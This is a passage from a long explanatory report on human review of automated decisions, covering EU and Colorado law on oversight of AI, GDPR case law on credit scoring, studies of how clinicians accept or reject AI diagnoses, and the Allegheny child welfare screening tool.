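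The delay does not cover every duty. FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, warns its members in its *AI Act update* (2026) that the transparency duties already apply to many of them. The weakened duty on staff knowledge also applies. The Act used to require deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Deployers must now take measures to support this knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A bank could meet this duty even if none of its loan officers understood the scoring system.

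The EU justified the delay by citing late technical standards and member states that had not set up their authorities in time. These are good reasons for giving developers longer, since they need to know what to build. They are weaker for deployers, because a bank can train its loan officers and give them authority without a European standard. But the bank depends on the developer's instructions, which developers do not have to provide in the required form until the same date.

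Some systems may stay outside the Act even after 2027. Under the revised Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on the market before that date. A private bank could therefore install an old model in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 as long as the model's design stayed the same. The article does not specify whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change. If it does, the exemption may be short-lived, because lenders have reason to update credit models as borrowers and the economy change.

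Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the EU postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But it concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. An applicant refused this month could cite Article 86, though a court might well find that it does not apply yet because no system is legally classed as high-risk.

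The Omnibus may also ease the rules for medical devices. It allows the Commission to limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to regulated products if existing safety law gives equivalent protection. Those articles include Article 14 but not Article 26. For a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, medical device law might therefore replace some of the developer's oversight duties, but the hospital would still have to assign oversight to trained people with authority and support.

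### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers the loan application today. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

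In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union made it much harder for the bank to argue that the processing was not "solely" automated because a loan officer made the decision.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the weights of different factors, calling them a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision and that it had only supplied a number.

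The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant credit. The German court that referred the case said a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would be left with a gap in protection, because she could not use her rights against SCHUFA and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

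The test therefore depends on what the loan officer does with the score. If she follows it in 98 cases out of 100 without opening the file, her signature adds very little. The decision is much more plausibly hers if she reads the payslips, asks about the missed payment and regularly reaches a different result. The Court set no percentage threshold, so national courts have to judge this on the facts. It also ruled on a score from an outside agency, whereas the bank in the example runs the system itself. It would be strange if the applicant had less protection because the bank produced both the score and the refusal, but the Court did not decide that point.

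The Court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. Loan applicants can already use this right, without waiting for Article 86 to apply.

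In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. The proposal is part of a wider package that also included the Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the GDPR changes as still under negotiation in August. For now, the original Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment stand.

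### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed its first AI act, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls it the first American law to impose broad duties on developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems. The act never took effect. It was due to start in June 2026, according to the National Law Review, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

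Under the replacement law, deployers have to do much less before they use a system. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the legislature removed the duties of care, the risk assessments and the notices to the attorney general, and required notices to consumers instead. The AI company xAI has challenged Colorado's AI legislation in court, but any complaint about the duties in the 2024 act matters little in practice now that the legislature has repealed them.

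The new act covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It applies only if a system materially influences a decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), this means the output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. If the bank in the example were in Denver, a score of 41 that led to a refusal would meet both conditions.

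ZwillGen, a law firm, considers the new act's material influence test somewhat narrower than the 2024 act's, which covered outputs merely capable of altering a decision. It also notes that human review does not automatically take a system outside the new act. But if a reviewer checks every output against the inputs and exercises independent judgement, the deployer might be able to argue that the system did not materially influence the result.

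That argument has some appeal, since accepting it would reward employers and lenders for reviewing decisions properly. But an applicant whose case went to a careful reviewer could then lose the right to notice and a second look, and careful reviewers make mistakes too. The argument would be hard to sustain for the hiring system described earlier, because the ranking has already determined which applications recruiters read, however thoughtfully they read them.

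### Notices and human review in Colorado

The Denver bank would have to tell applicants about the system before using it, although a prominent public notice near the point of application is enough. If the bank then refuses a loan, or offers terms bad enough to substantially limit access to credit, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also tell the applicant her rights and how to find out the system's name, version and developer, as well as the kinds of data it used. The notices lenders already send under federal credit laws count if they also contain what Colorado requires.

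After an unfavourable decision, the applicant can ask how to correct inaccurate personal data. She can have the bank correct an incorrect income figure, but the act does not require the bank to correct opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for meaningful human review. She has no right to opt out of automated processing, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026).

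For human review to be meaningful under the act, the deployer must designate a trained person with authority to approve, change or override the decision. That person must consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. For the loan, this means reading the payslips rather than a summary generated from them. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and main limitations, the categories of input and the principal factors behind the output. The bank does not have to disclose source code or other trade secrets.

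This is better than the EU text in two respects. It includes knowledge of the inputs, which Sterz and colleagues criticised the EU Act's list for omitting, and it describes what the reviewer does as well as what she is able to do. However, it does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the first decision, and it sets no minimum time for the review.

The larger weakness is that deployers have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. A lender could argue that half an hour of a loan officer's time costs more than the lender earns on a $300 loan. An employer that rejected 5,000 applicants for one post could say that it cannot review them all. Some limit is understandable, because a small business might otherwise face more requests than its staff could handle. But the argument is most convincing for organisations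 that automate many decisions, where a faulty system can harm the most people.

The attorney general could narrow this gap. The act requires the office to adopt rules on notices, correction and review by 1 January 2027, when the duties begin. It also permits rules on material influence, including examples and presumptions. Before adopting any of these rules, the office must take written comments and hold at least one public hearing. A sensible rule would prevent a deployer from using the number of people its system rejects to justify reviewing none of those decisions.

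The act also has large exemptions. Most of it does not apply to medical devices that the FDA oversees, or to health care providers and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except when those organisations make employment decisions. Hospitals still have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and separate disclosure rules apply to decisions about who gets financial help. Insurers covered by an existing Colorado law on algorithms count as complying with the act. So although the act lists health care among its subjects, it gives most patients little beyond the general notice.

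### Enforcement and liability in Colorado

Only the attorney general can enforce the duties on notice, records, correction and review. If the office thinks a company can fix a violation, it must first give the company 60 days to do so. The office can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the requirement expires at the start of 2030. Applicants cannot sue under the new act, but they keep any claims they had under other laws, such as anti-discrimination laws.

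Enforcement may be limited at first. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. The budget may grow, since the duties begin halfway through that year, but the same small team also has to help write the rules. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on how many cases the office brought and how many cure periods it offered. Deployers must keep records for at least three years, which should help if an investigation starts late.

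The act also divides liability when an AI-influenced decision breaks Colorado's discrimination laws. If a hiring tool marks down older applicants and the employer keeps using it after staff complain, a court would allocate fault between the developer and the employer according to what each did wrong. The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or otherwise provided for. An employer that used a shift-scheduling tool to decide whom to hire would probably be solely liable.

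The act does not make each party liable for the whole sum unless existing law already does. If the court assigned 70% of the fault to a developer that has since gone bankrupt, the applicant might recover only the employer's 30% and bear the rest of the loss.

It also voids indemnification clauses that would make an employer pay for discrimination the developer caused, or the reverse. An exception protects developers who met their documentation duties and whose customers used the system in ways the developer had not provided for. Both sides can still buy insurance. Without this limit, a large developer could use its bargaining power to undo the division of fault before anyone brought a claim. Liability for physical harm, including under the EU's product liability rules, is a separate subject.

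California's September 2026 law is narrower, covering firing decisions that employers leave to AI alone. Such a rule has the same problem as the word "solely" in the GDPR, because an employer can have a manager approve each dismissal and then argue that a person made the decision. Employees are hardly better off if that manager receives fifty names and has no time to open the personnel files. California's privacy regulations draw a similar line for automated decisions in general. ZwillGen notes that they exclude systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review, an exclusion that Colorado did not adopt.

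### Review before a decision or after it

The EU Act aims to have someone in a position to override an output before it causes harm, while Colorado relies on the affected person to object afterwards. The EU approach does not necessarily mean that someone reads every case, because Article 14 requires the ability to intervene and leaves the method partly to the developer and the deployer. If a bank chooses to review cases in advance, the advantages and drawbacks are easy to compare with those of review on request.

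Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a year, refuses 3,000 and is wrong about 300 of those refusals. A five-minute review would catch a third of the wrong refusals, and a thirty-minute review would catch all of them. One refused applicant in ten would ask for a review, whether or not the refusal was wrong. These figures are invented, but they show what the choice depends on.

| Approach | Staff time | Wrong refusals corrected |
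|---|---|---|
| Five-minute review of every application before the decision | 833 hours | 100 |
| Five-minute review of every proposed refusal before the lender sends it | 250 hours | 100 |
| Thirty-minute review for refused applicants who ask | 150 hours | 30 |

Review on request takes the least time, but it leaves 270 people wrongly refused. Checking proposed refusals in advance corrects more errors per hour than either alternative, and a lender could do it under either law. But if 40% of wrongly refused applicants asked for a review, and one in ten of the other refused applicants still did, review on request would correct 120 refusals in 195 hours, more than either alternative would in total. Its value therefore depends heavily on whether people know they can object and have some idea of what went wrong, so Colorado's notices matter as much as its right to review.

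Later review can also draw on what the applicant knows, an advantage that the table leaves out. She may know that a debt in her file belongs to someone with the same name, which a loan officer working from the file alone would have no reason to suspect. The reviewer also starts with a specific complaint, which gives her more reason to concentrate than a routine file does. But people don't appeal when they are approved, so if the system approves applicants who cannot afford to repay, only monitoring by the lender is likely to reveal it.

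By the time a later review finds a mistake, an employer may have hired someone else, whereas a lender can usually still make the loan. Review before the decision is therefore more useful in hiring, and it should include some applications the system ranked too low for recruiters to see. Its value still depends on how many errors reviewers catch after seeing the system's suggestion. The one-in-three figure above is a guess, and neither law can guarantee it, but researchers have measured how clinicians perform in this situation.

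## Clinicians reviewing AI diagnoses: when people accept and reject outputs

Whether a doctor's review improves on an AI's output depends on how often she catches wrong outputs and how often she rejects correct ones. A good tool produces many more correct outputs than wrong ones, so even a low rate of mistaken rejections can cancel out the benefit of review.

### When review lowers the error rate

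Suppose a tool reads head scans and reports either "bleed" or "no bleed". Let e be the share of its outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that the radiologist rejects, and f the share of correct outputs that she rejects. Rejecting an output flips it to the other answer. The errors left after review are the wrong outputs she accepted and the correct outputs she rejected, so

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

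The table shows the results for a hypothetical radiologist who reviews 2,000 scans from tools of different quality. She rejects half of the wrong outputs (d = 50%) and one in twenty of the correct ones (f = 5%).

| Wrong outputs before review | Wrong outputs she corrects | Correct outputs she spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (20%) | 200 | 80 | 280 (14%) |
| 200 (10%) | 100 | 90 | 190 (9.5%) |
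| 100 (5%) | 50 | 95 | 145 (7.25%) |
| 40 (2%) | 20 | 98 | 118 (5.9%) |

Her review slightly reduces errors when the tool has a 10% error rate but increases them when the rate is 5%. She breaks even when the tool's error rate, e, equals f / (d + f), which is about 9.1% here. If the hospital replaced the 10% tool with the 5% one, she would have to reject fewer than about 2.6% of correct outputs for her review to reduce errors.

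The formula assumes only two possible answers, but a doctor choosing among twenty diagnoses can reject a wrong one and pick another wrong one. The formula also treats d and f as fixed. People probably reject fewer outputs from a tool with a good record, and the errors that remain in a better tool may be harder to spot.

It also counts both kinds of error as equally bad, but missing sepsis is much worse than making an unnecessary check. At Michigan, about 5% of the hospitalisations that the sepsis model did not flag involved sepsis. That is below the break-even rate, so on a simple count of errors, a doctor with this d and f should not second-guess the model when it raises no alert. If the hospital treats a missed case as even twice as bad as an unnecessary check, the second look is worth having.

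The formula compares clinician review with letting the AI decide alone. Most hospitals are not considering letting the AI decide alone, and want to know whether a doctor does better with the tool than without it. Gaube and colleagues reserve "synergy" for a more demanding result, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

### Accepting wrong advice

Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, a common knee injury, in 200 MRI cases. Each clinician read every case twice, once with an AI diagnosis on the screen and once without, in random order with a 14-day break in between. This crossover design has the advantage of comparing each clinician's own readings with and without AI.

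With the AI, average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Orthopaedic surgeons without training in sports medicine gained the most, going from 79.0% to 95.5%. The study's counts also give values for the formula. The AI was wrong in 9.1% of the readings, and the clinicians rejected about 67% of its wrong diagnoses and less than 1% of its correct ones. That left an error rate of 3.6%, better than either the clinicians or the AI achieved alone. (The clinicians could also answer "mucoid degeneration" or "uncertain", so this was not a pure yes-or-no decision.)

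The AI still did some harm on the readings it got wrong, where clinicians were right about 77% of the time without it and 67% with it. In 132 of the 8,000 readings, a clinician who had been right unaided gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis, and these cases made up 45.5% of the errors that remained. The researchers then interviewed 20 of the clinicians, all of whom denied that the AI had misled them. A hospital should therefore not expect an accurate answer when it asks its doctors whether they rely too much on a tool.

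*Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse when they were given wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the ratings up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

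According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, because no real tool was involved. The difference in tasks may also explain part of the gap between the two experiments. A ligament is usually either torn or intact, but choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories is partly a matter of judgement, so a suggestion can more easily sway the reader.

Wrong advice from a language model has a similar effect, even on doctors who have learned about its weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI before working through six fictitious cases, for which they could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some with deliberate,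 clinically significant errors. The group given errors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against about 85% for the other group.

About 30% of the participants did not consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap could mean that wrong advice made doctors perform worse than usual, that correct advice made the others perform better, or both. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not enable these doctors to screen out the errors.

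Doctors may miss an AI's mistakes even when they have the evidence to correct them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which physicians saw an AI's classification of patients and information about how well a treatment worked. The classification was wrong both times. In the first experiment the treatment worked equally well for both groups of patients, and in the second it worked for neither. The physicians trusted the classification in both experiments, and in the second they did not notice that the treatment was useless. These results cast doubt on the hope, common in hospitals, that staff will learn a tool's faults by seeing how patients fare.

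### Rejecting correct advice

Under-reliance, the opposite error to automation bias, means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. It gets less attention, perhaps because a doctor who wrongly overrules an AI system looks like any other doctor who made a mistake.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to a language model (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Access did not significantly improve physicians' scores, even though the model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

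Some of them may have asked poor questions and received poor answers, so this does not prove that they rejected correct advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence. Radiologists in the study received AI predictions for chest X-rays but gave them too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. As a result, AI assistance did not improve their diagnoses on average.

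Over-reliance and under-reliance can occur in the same person. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested primary care physicians and medical students on diagnosing ear infections with advice from a made-up AI. It reports each error as a ratio, where a value above 1 means the harmful response was more common. Medical students scored 1.4 for following wrong advice and 1.1 for keeping their own wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. Physicians with at least 11 years of experience scored 0.9 and 0.68 on the same measures.

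These ratios are crude, but they suggest that clinicians can catch more errors without rejecting more correct outputs. The experienced physicians had a higher d and a lower f, probably because they could tell which advice to trust. Telling inexperienced staff to be more sceptical would not have the same result, since general scepticism tends to raise both d and f.

### Comparing the combination with the best of the two

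*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the main summary of the earlier evidence, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decisions, such as diagnosing a disease or spotting a fake review. Results were more promising for content-creation tasks.

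Combining people with AI tended to improve the result when the people outperformed the AI. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. To improve on a very accurate tool, a reviewer has to know quite precisely when it is wrong, and someone who is worse at the task will often lack that knowledge.

There are exceptions to the average, such as the knee study, where clinicians using the tool did better than either clinicians or the tool alone. In more recent trials, the gap between AI alone and clinicians using it has narrowed but has not clearly reversed. *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial, tested 70 American physicians on the same cases that Goh and colleagues had used. This time the language model followed a set procedure. It analysed the case, set out where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the physician's,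 and criticised each diagnosis. Physicians with conventional resources scored 75%, and those with the AI scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether the physician or the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of physicians who used it.

That is a much better result than the 2024 trial found, and the researchers credit the procedure, since the AI's own score had barely changed between the two trials. But the gain was over physicians without AI. Nothing in the trial showed that having a physician in the loop made the AI's diagnoses more accurate. (The cases were written summaries, so it could not test what a physician learns from examining a patient, which may be where a person adds the most.)

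### Judging before seeing the output

Having doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's is an appealing remedy for automation bias, and it seems to reduce deference. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first.

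However, less deference does not always lead to better decisions. Suppose a remedy makes the radiologist more sceptical, so that she rejects 60% of wrong outputs instead of 50%, and 7% of correct ones instead of 5%. With a tool that errs 10% of the time, she would catch more errors, but the final error rate would rise from 9.5% to 10.3%. A study that measures only how often people agree with the AI, or only how often they catch its mistakes, would not show this increase.

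Everett and colleagues tested whether physicians do better when they see the AI's analysis before answering or after. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the two groups, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest difference. Physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on final diagnoses and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most. Deferring to the AI probably helped because it was better than the physicians at these cases, and the same deference to a worse tool would have done harm.

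People who answer first can still be swayed by the AI's output afterwards. In the answer-first group, physicians' scores on those decisions rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* found a similar effect when participants interpreted X-rays before receiving AI feedback. After the feedback, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

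The order also affected the AI. When physicians entered their answers first, the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, included all three of their initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The model appears to have anchored on the physician's diagnoses. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the doctor's answer from the model until the model has produced its own.

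The evidence so far shows that judging a case before seeing the AI's output changes how much people agree with the AI, but it doesn't show that their final decisions improve. Judging first is probably still sensible where the tool is no better than the staff. It also leaves a record of the doctor's initial judgment, which would help anyone measuring d and f later.

### Showing uncertainty

The knee study shows that displaying an AI's confidence is not enough by itself to help people decide when to reject its output. The screen showed the AI's confidence with a colour bar, which the researchers explained before the test. They also warned clinicians not to rely on diagnoses with low confidence, but misleading advice still did the most harm in a range where the displayed confidence was only 25%. Over roughly that range, clinicians were less accurate with the AI than without it. Every clinician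 saw the confidence display, so the study cannot show how many errors, if any, it prevented.

A stronger warning worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a preprint, reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Three of ChatGPT's recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating produced by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

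The improvement was in final decisions, not just in agreement. It may be hard to reproduce in a hospital, though, because half of the trial's recommendations were wrong. With far fewer errors, a red light would more often be a false alarm, and doctors might learn to ignore it as they do other alerts. The rating also depends on other models detecting the mistake. Researchers planted these errors, which may make them easier to detect than errors that several models share because they were trained on similar data. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it's unclear whether the benchmark figure is worth showing.

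### Explanations

Evidence is mixed on whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps doctors find the flaw in a bad diagnosis. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments in which the AI explained itself and those in which it did not. A team led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan gave clinicians predictions from deliberately biased imaging models. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and adding explanations only reduced the loss to about nine, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

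A doctor can check more in a language model's written reasoning than in a highlighted image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | Cases in which its top diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
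|---|---|---|
| List of five possible diagnoses with reasons | 13 of 20 | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors. They may well be right, but the types of advice that helped radiologists more were also more accurate, so some of the improvement could have come from better advice rather than better checking. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the plain diagnosis was also no longer statistically significant at the 5% level after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics. To separate the effect of better checking from that of better advice, an experiment would have to present the same diagnoses with and without the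 reasoning.

*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade summary of the experiment, reports that giving doctors a list of possible diagnoses created a higher risk of their following incorrect advice. This was disappointing because doctors use such lists themselves to avoid settling on an answer too early. A plausible reason is that each entry came with its own justification, so a wrong diagnosis at the top of the list looked as if the model had weighed it against the alternatives.

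### Sending only some cases to a person

The formula suggests concentrating review where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the tool with the 10% error rate can sort its 2,000 scans by confidence, with 40 errors among 1,600 confident outputs and 160 among 400 uncertain ones. If the radiologist from the earlier example reviews everything, 190 errors remain. If she reviews only the 400 uncertain outputs, 132 remain, with a fifth of the work. This assumes she is as good at the uncertain scans as at the rest, which is optimistic because scans that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too.

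Few hospitals would leave 1,600 scans entirely to software, but they could hide the AI's output when it is likely to mislead and leave those cases to the doctor. The knee researchers estimated the effect of withholding the AI's diagnosis in the 16 riskiest of 200 cases. The AI would have misled clinicians in 41.7% fewer readings, but total errors would have fallen by only 8.6%, partly because clinicians would also have lost some useful corrections. The researchers made this estimate by substituting the clinicians' unaided answers in those cases, without running a new test. They also used the same data to choose which cases to withhold, so a hospital should expect a smaller benefit on new patients.

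In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance* (2026), Brown, Wrenn and colleagues develop the same idea with a separate model that selects which predictions to withhold. They are particularly concerned with patient groups for whom the main model is less accurate, because a clinician who generally trusts the tool has no obvious reason to trust it less for those patients.

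The best evidence for selective review comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomised about 106,000 women, an AI system scored each mammogram in one group for risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and false alarms hardly increased. Later results showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screening rounds. This is reassuring because the extra cancers detected could otherwise have been mostly harmless tumours.

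MASAI is much stronger evidence than an experiment with written cases because it measured final decisions about real patients. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial does not support removing people from easy cases. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, and the results do not show how much of the benefit came from these marks rather than from sorting.

### AI as second reader

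Screening programmes can also use the AI in place of one of the two radiologists. The radiologist and the AI each assess the mammogram, and if either finds something suspicious, radiologists discuss the case before deciding whether to recall the woman. Because any disagreement leads to a discussion, no one has to override the AI alone and in a hurry.

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) compared different pairs of readers on the same 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system assessed every mammogram. One radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, and two radiologists found 250. This met the study's goal of showing that one radiologist with AI was not meaningfully worse than two radiologists.

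Final decisions were therefore at least as good with half as many initial human readings. The arrangement works because screening already has a second reader and a meeting to settle disagreements. In an emergency department where one doctor reads scans at night, adding an AI as second reader would create disagreements that the doctor would have to settle alone, by accepting or rejecting the AI's output.

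### Loss of skill

These experiments measure how people perform with AI over a few hours or, in the screening trials, after long experience working without it. If regular use of AI weakens clinicians' own skills, they will catch fewer of its errors over time and do worse when the system is down.

The most discussed evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with those the doctors did without it afterwards. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

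A drop of six percentage points would matter, because doctors who find fewer adenomas have more patients who later develop bowel cancer. But the study was observational, so something other than the AI may have changed between the two periods. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The detection rate with AI in the second period was about 25%, also below the rate before the centres introduced the system. Since such systems generally increase detection, this suggests that a heavier workload or a different mix of patients explains at least part of the fall.

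Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. After three months with software that draws a box around each polyp, a doctor might pay less attention when the boxes are missing, and a few sessions without the software could restore that attention. This would be easier to fix than deskilling, though just as bad for patients in the meantime. These doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the study also provides no evidence about trainees who have never worked without AI and may never acquire the skill. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the system for a year, then tested both groups without it, would give a much clearer answer.

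## Overrides in child welfare screening and bail decisions

Researchers cannot ethically give child protection workers false risk scores for real families, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did so by accident. Researchers later found that workers had corrected for many of the wrong scores. Studies of American judges who receive risk scores are less encouraging. Both groups could override the system, so having that power does not explain why the workers seem to have used it better.

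### A call to the Allegheny hotline

When someone calls the county's hotline about possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to screen the report in, which sends an investigator to the family, or to screen it out. Regulations require an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse. For other allegations, the worker relies on what the caller said and on county records about the children and adults involved. These records hold hundreds of items, including past welfare cases and criminal history. Few workers could weigh them all for every call.

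In August 2016 the county began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses the records into a score from 1 to 20. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology developed the tool, and the county is the deployer. In the first version, as described in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), one model estimated the chance that a child would be placed outside the home, and another the chance of a further call about the child. The tool converted each probability into a rank from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest rank for any child in the report. It did not explain the score or display the inputs.

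If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a worker could still screen the report out with a supervisor's approval. Staff followed 61% of these flags between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

Some of this resistance came from doubts about the tool. Only half of the call screeners who answered a survey were confident that the tool assessed risk accurately (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation*, 2019). The doubters worried that it ignored a family's circumstances, such as whether the family was already receiving services and doing better.

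### What workers did with wrong scores

The fault was in the live database queries, which wrongly returned zeros for some inputs. Part of a family's history could therefore be missing from the calculation but still appear in the records the worker could open. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores afterwards and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Some mismatches had other causes, such as the county later identifying a different adult as the perpetrator. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to show whether workers followed them blindly. The analysis covered 11,802 reports in which the worker had a real choice.

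| What the screen showed | What it should have shown | Share that workers screened in |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory screen-in | All cases, whether or not the flag was correct | 66% |
| Mandatory screen-in | No such flag | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same score or a lower one | About 30% |

Workers rejected 43% of the wrong flags. They accepted 66% of all flags, correct and wrong, so they must have rejected fewer than 34% of the correct ones. They were selective, but they still investigated most of the wrongly flagged families. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since a report can be worrying for reasons that no score captures.

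Workers corrected better for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Reports that should have been flagged had about the same chance of being investigated whatever score workers saw, even when the placement score shown was more than 12 points too low. Workers clearly corrected for scores that were too high only in the top band.

Workers took the tool into account. Before the county introduced it, they screened in 58% of the reports that the corrected calculation would have flagged, and afterwards they screened in 71%. The overall screen-in rate stayed at around 45%, probably because the county was already investigating as many reports as it could.

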